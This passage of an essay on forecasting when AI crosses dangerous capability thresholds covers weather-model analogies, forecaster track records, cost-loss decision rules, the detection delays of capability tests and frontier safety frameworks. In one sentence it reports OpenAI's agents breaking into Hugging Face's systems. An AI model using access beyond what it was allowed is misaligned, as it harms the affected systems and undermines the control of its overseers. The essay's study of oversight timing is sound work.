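The result depends partly on which data set is treated as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records for the year, and its older reconstruction, ERA5, contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble did better on some measures. The AI ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although WeatherNext 2's advantage three days ahead shrank to 10%. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that AI models are worse at extrapolating.

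Messori and colleagues' November review still puts physics models ahead on record-breaking events. But only a handful of the papers it reviews address such events, and it leaves out both October studies because it covers only peer-reviewed work. Physics World reports that the April study's team is now running its own tests of AI ensembles.

### Whether theory wins outside past experience

After these studies, the broad claim that theory-based models forecast better outside past experience no longer holds for record heat. The narrower claim that they forecast intensity better has more support. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's ensemble forecast the tracks of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics ensemble did, but it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately.

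An event that sets a local record may also resemble events from other places in a model's training data. Messori and colleagues describe the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. When other researchers removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, the model struggled to predict the most powerful ones. A data-driven model therefore seems to need similar cases in its training data, though not necessarily from the same region.

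Theoretical estimates of what data-driven forecasting could do were also too low. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that skilful forecasting from data alone would need about 10^30 years of records, whereas today's AI weather models learned from about 40 years. The paper's explanation is that the models learn how small, fast motions affect the large-scale weather without reproducing the rapid growth of errors that those motions cause.

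This evidence gives forecasters little reason to favour theory when predicting the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability. The equations of physics still apply to weather that nobody has seen before, but no theory of AI progress is as well supported. Forecasters should instead check whether a theory that predicted an unprecedented event also predicted many events that didn't happen.

### The AI forecasting record

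Most of the recent AI forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of these forecasts, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts from a separate survey with results from the end of 2025.

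| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (Epoch AI's survey) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% (Epoch AI's survey) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% a year early |
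| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The survey's largest miss was on hacking, the subject closest to a dangerous capability threshold. Other forecasts, about mathematics, were further off. Todd reports that in December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

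The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On the 38 questions that closed by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more, despite their experience in forecasting.

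In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The new guess may have been too high. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September, it would be about 80 hours at the end of the year.

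None of these tests separates theory-based from data-driven forecasts. Participants mixed arguments and trends in their own ways, and the surveys recorded only the final numbers. Todd's explanation of his misses includes errors from both trends and theory. He had often forecast a point halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, and progress followed the faster one. He had also reasoned that AI might find new insights much harder than problems with known answers, and the gap turned out to be small. The *AI 2027* scenario, which drew on both trends and a theory of automated research, did comparatively well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. But the scenario may have done well because it was among the most aggressive forecasts in a period of fast progress. A useful panel would collect a trend forecast, a theory-based forecast and a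 combined forecast from each member, and all three would be scored.

### How many outcomes it takes

In 2024 the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argued that it would take decades to millennia to establish whether probabilistic forecasts of US presidential elections are reliable. Results from the 50 states provide less evidence than 50 independent results would, because the states share polling errors.

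A simple calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability p, and another differs by δ. For the better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score to reach two standard errors:

questions needed ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

| Comparison | True probability | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% against 50% | 70% | 84 |
| 70% against 60% | 70% | 336 |
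| Trend model's 60% against theory's 2% | 60% | 11 |
| Pool's 31% against either model | 31% | 41 |

Presidential elections happen every four years, so 84 elections take 336 years and 336 elections take more than 1,300. The last two rows use the running example. Showing that a pool beats its parts takes far more questions than telling the parts from each other, because the pool lies between them.

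Questions about AI thresholds are also not independent. If the score differences on n questions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 thresholds provide as much evidence as about 1.9 independent questions, and adding more thresholds would never raise that above two. A few crossings by a handful of companies therefore can't show whether a combined forecast beats its parts.

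Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 illustrate the problem on a small scale. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted about three of the easier tasks as done. Among the harder ones, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably done. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But even if AI finishes all five easier tasks by December, that would be weak evidence that her probabilities for them were too low, because it would happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵) if they were right and the tasks were independent.

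Larger contests can be inconclusive too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. How the bots were combined made a much larger difference, as a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Anyone repeating that comparison should choose the ten bots using a separate set of questions, because the best performers on any set owe part of their lead to luck.

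### Scoring the steps as well as the result

Forecasters can get more evidence from the same history by scoring the predictions that lead up to a threshold. A theory-based model might forecast next year's computing power, the efficiency of algorithms, a benchmark score and how much AI speeds up researchers. Measuring these quantities reveals more about a model than checking only whether the threshold was crossed. Cotra's 2020 model assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, which researchers could have checked long before 2050. METR's estimate of AI's contribution to research exposed a problem in the AI Futures Model within three months of an update.

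Scoring each step can also show which one is wrong. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from an AI forecasting contest that began in 2019 and found that forecasters overestimated growth in computing power but underestimated progress on benchmarks. Since computing power grew less than they expected, they probably underestimated what AI could achieve with a given amount of it. If they had only been asked when AI would reach some threshold, the two errors would have partly cancelled, hiding both.

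Before any results arrive, the forecaster should state how each one would change the final forecast. Otherwise it is easy to treat a correct prediction about chips as support for a claim about weapons. Cotra didn't automatically raise her probability of fully automated AI research when the simpler milestones came early, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

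## Deciding when to act on the forecast

To use a forecast to decide when to start building safeguards, a safety team also needs to know how long they take to build and how much risk of finishing late it will accept. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for choosing how much risk to accept.

### The cost-loss rule

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from bad weather. If the weather has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so it is worth acting when:

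p > C/L

Suppose, for illustration, that acting means a loss of 1, and waiting means a loss of 5 if AI crosses the threshold. The team should then act if the chance of crossing is above 20%. In the running example, the linear pool gives a 31% chance that AI will cross the threshold within two years. The expected loss from waiting is 1.55, so the team should act. The mean of log-odds gives 15%, which lowers the expected loss from waiting to 0.75, so the team should hold off. Only the pooling rule differs between the two cases. A forecaster who publishes one average should therefore also publish the other, along with the trend model's 60% and the theory-based model's 2%.

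The disagreement also shows where more work would help. Allowing for a mistake in the theory's main assumption raised its forecast from 2% to 7.6%, and the two pooling rules then gave forecasts of 34% and 26%. Both are above the limit, so the team can act without deciding which rule is better.

The loss is harder to estimate for AI than for weather, because crossing a threshold does no damage by itself. If 1% of unprotected crossings led to a catastrophe costing 500, the expected loss would be 5. If safeguards prevented only 60% of that loss, L would be 3 and the limit would rise from 20% to 33%, just above the linear pool's forecast. The limit also depends on who bears the cost and the loss. A developer that bears the whole cost of safeguards but only two-fifths of the loss has a limit of 50%, while society's limit is still 20%. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept the same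 forecast but disagree about whether to act.

Which model is better can depend on the user's cost-loss ratio. For record heat, ECMWF's physics model was a better choice than the AI model Aurora only if a miss did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. If protection costs 1 and an unprotected loss costs 5, a false alarm wastes 1 and a miss costs 4 more than protection would have, so the physics model is better. If the loss is 3, a miss costs only 2 more, so Aurora is better. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* similarly found that in some southern European cities, the physics model suits users whose protection is cheap relative to their losses.

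### When people stop listening

Acting at 20% means accepting many false alarms. If the forecasts are well calibrated, four out of five forecasts of exactly 20% end without a crossing. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, examine what happens if false alarms make people ignore warnings. In their simplest model, forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the share of warnings that people follow equals the limit for issuing one. If c is the cost-loss ratio, the best limit is:

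(2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3

For a ratio of 20%, this gives 60%, three times the standard limit. Even if protection costs almost nothing, the best limit is 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But a higher limit reduced average costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms.

This argument applies to public warnings and to advice that governments can ignore, but a developer that controls its own safeguards can act at 20% without persuading anyone else.

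### Counting back from the crossing

The two-year forecast in the running example suits safeguards that take two years to build. For other build times, the team needs the probability of a crossing by each date. Suppose safeguards cost C for every month they are in place, and each month without them after a crossing costs L. They are worth having from the month when the chance that AI has already crossed reaches C/L, so:

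start date = date when the cumulative probability reaches C/L − time needed to build

The table extends the running example with more invented probabilities.

| Months from now | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5% | 12% | 20% | 31% | 40% | 48% |
| Mean of log-odds | 2% | 5% | 9% | 15% | 20% | 26% |

With a limit of 20%, the safeguards should be ready within 18 months under the linear pool and within 30 months under the mean of log-odds.

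| Time needed to build | Start date, linear pool | Start date, mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
| 18 months | Now | In 12 months |
| 24 months | Six months ago | In 6 months |

If the start date has already passed, building safeguards is no longer enough to keep the risk within the limit. The team would also have to slow development, restrict access to the model or find a temporary protection that is quicker to build.

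Build times are uncertain too. Under the linear pool, an 18-month project that starts now has a 20% chance of finishing after the capability arrives. If the project has a 50% chance of overrunning by a year, that risk rises to 30%.

Each safeguard needs its own start date because some take longer to build than others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company fairly quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, but then had to check other research workloads one by one. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which could shorten build times while faster progress brings thresholds closer. Nobody has measured whether the shorter build times would make up for the earlier thresholds.

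### How late tests can be

A team could instead wait for a test to show that AI has crossed the threshold. Its safeguards would then be late by the whole build time plus any delay in detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model that delay. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and assume that tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. The highest level that any test detects is therefore a lower bound on the real level. If AI has reached level y and the threshold is y*, the chance that tests have detected the crossing is:

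1 − exp(−k × (y − y*))

Here k is the sensitivity of the tests. When the level of danger is one unit above the threshold, tests with a sensitivity of 2 have an 86% chance of having detected the crossing, and tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 39% chance. If sensitivity varies with the level of danger, the sum of the sensitivities between y* and y replaces k × (y − y*).

In the main examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI gains one unit per time step. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones. The average delays include only the crossings that tests eventually detect.

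| Tests | Strong: delay | Strong: missed | Weak: delay | Weak: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The weak tests' average delay is shorter in the second row only because they miss many of the crossings they would otherwise have detected late.

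The gaps in this model are levels of danger that tests cover poorly. The time between tests adds a separate delay. If a developer tests every six months and an AI is equally likely to cross a danger threshold at any point, even perfect tests detect the crossing three months late on average. Testing every month would cut that delay to about two weeks, but it would not make up for weak tests. Bova and colleagues assume that a test which misses an ability once will miss it again, so repeating the test adds nothing. Detection then requires new tests, or an AI that has become dangerous enough for the existing harder tests to detect it.

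Forecasts can help testers decide which tests to build. Testers don't know how dangerous the next model will be, so Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near AI's current level and harder ones. If testers did know, they could put all their effort into tests at and just below the next model's level. If they test only near the current level, their estimates of danger fall further and further behind, but if they test only at a distant threshold, nobody sees AI approaching it and the developer may not have safeguards ready.

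A forecast based only on past test results can make the problem worse. If the tests have underestimated AI capabilities, the trend line is too low, and testers who follow it will aim the next tests at too low a capability level. A theory-based forecast that doesn't use those scores avoids this error. However, Bova and colleagues did not estimate the sensitivity of any real test, so their figures show how delays arise but not how long they last in practice.

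### What the rules ask for

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divide a model's major risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other companies. Developers have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

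The code contains three other duties that depend on forecasts:

- Run lighter tests at set trigger points, which can depend on time, training computation or stage of development.
- Leave a safety margin for progress after the assessment, for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.
- Take measures before proceeding if the risk is unacceptable, or if the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon will be.

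The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission will start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The duty to act on foreseeable risks gives the estimates some practical weight, but it also gives developers a reason to choose late dates. Outsiders may find it hard to check for this bias because developers give their full framework to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. That would reduce the effect of any one company's bias, but not of errors the companies share. An industry average date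 could also be too late for the leading developer, which will reach the next tier first and may have evidence that its rivals lack.

Company frameworks rely more on tests than on dates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The safety buffer below the critical level has to cover at least the progress expected between assessments. If scores rise by two points a month and assessments are six months apart, the alert should come at least 12 points below the critical level. If scores rise twice as fast, it should come at least 24 points below. The company says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

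Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow almost sixfold in that time, so tests triggered by computation alone would now need a very large buffer.

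Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The regular reports must include plans for monitoring risks, but they don't have to include an estimate of when a model will cross a threshold. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds, so outsiders have no fixed score to forecast.

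OpenAI promised in 2025 not to deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. That promise did not cover the risks that the model Astra created while still in development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover training as well.

### Whether fixed triggers are safer

Critics can reasonably object that a forecast such as 31% looks more authoritative than it is. It averages two models' probabilities, which differ by a factor of thirty, and too few thresholds have been crossed to show whether anyone's probabilities are calibrated. A company that wants to avoid pausing could choose the pooling rule that gives 15%. A fixed rule, such as pausing whenever an AI model passes a certain test, seems harder to manipulate.

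But a fixed rule doesn't avoid these judgements. Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning is making hidden assumptions about users' costs, losses and tolerance of false alarms. Choosing a test's cut-off involves similar assumptions, because lowering it causes more unnecessary pauses but misses fewer dangers. Stating the probabilities separately from the harm each kind of error would do lets other people challenge either one.

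The probabilities don't have to be precise, either. A decision-maker with a limit of 5% would act whichever pooled forecast they used, and one with a limit of 40% wouldn't act on either. The choice of forecast matters only if the limit is between 15% and 31%. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing a single figure, and often just as useful.

Companies can also change fixed triggers. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but he conceded that it was easy to get the opposite impression. Mowshowitz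 objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points suggest that a voluntary trigger offers less protection than its wording implies. The EU's AI Office has begun to limit one reason for abandoning triggers. It said in July 2026 that companies should use clauses about competitors' unsafe models only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

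Tests alone also come too late for any safeguard that takes longer to build than the warning they give. A sensible policy would have a company start preparing early if the forecast is high, but never let it ignore a test because the forecast is low. If the forecast is 2% but a test can't rule out the dangerous ability, the company should act on the test. If every test is negative but the forecast chance of a crossing within the build time is 31%, it should start building the safeguard. A company could still delay its preparations by choosing whichever way of averaging the forecasts gives the lower number, so it should commit to a pooling rule, a cost-loss ratio and a build time before it sees the forecasts.
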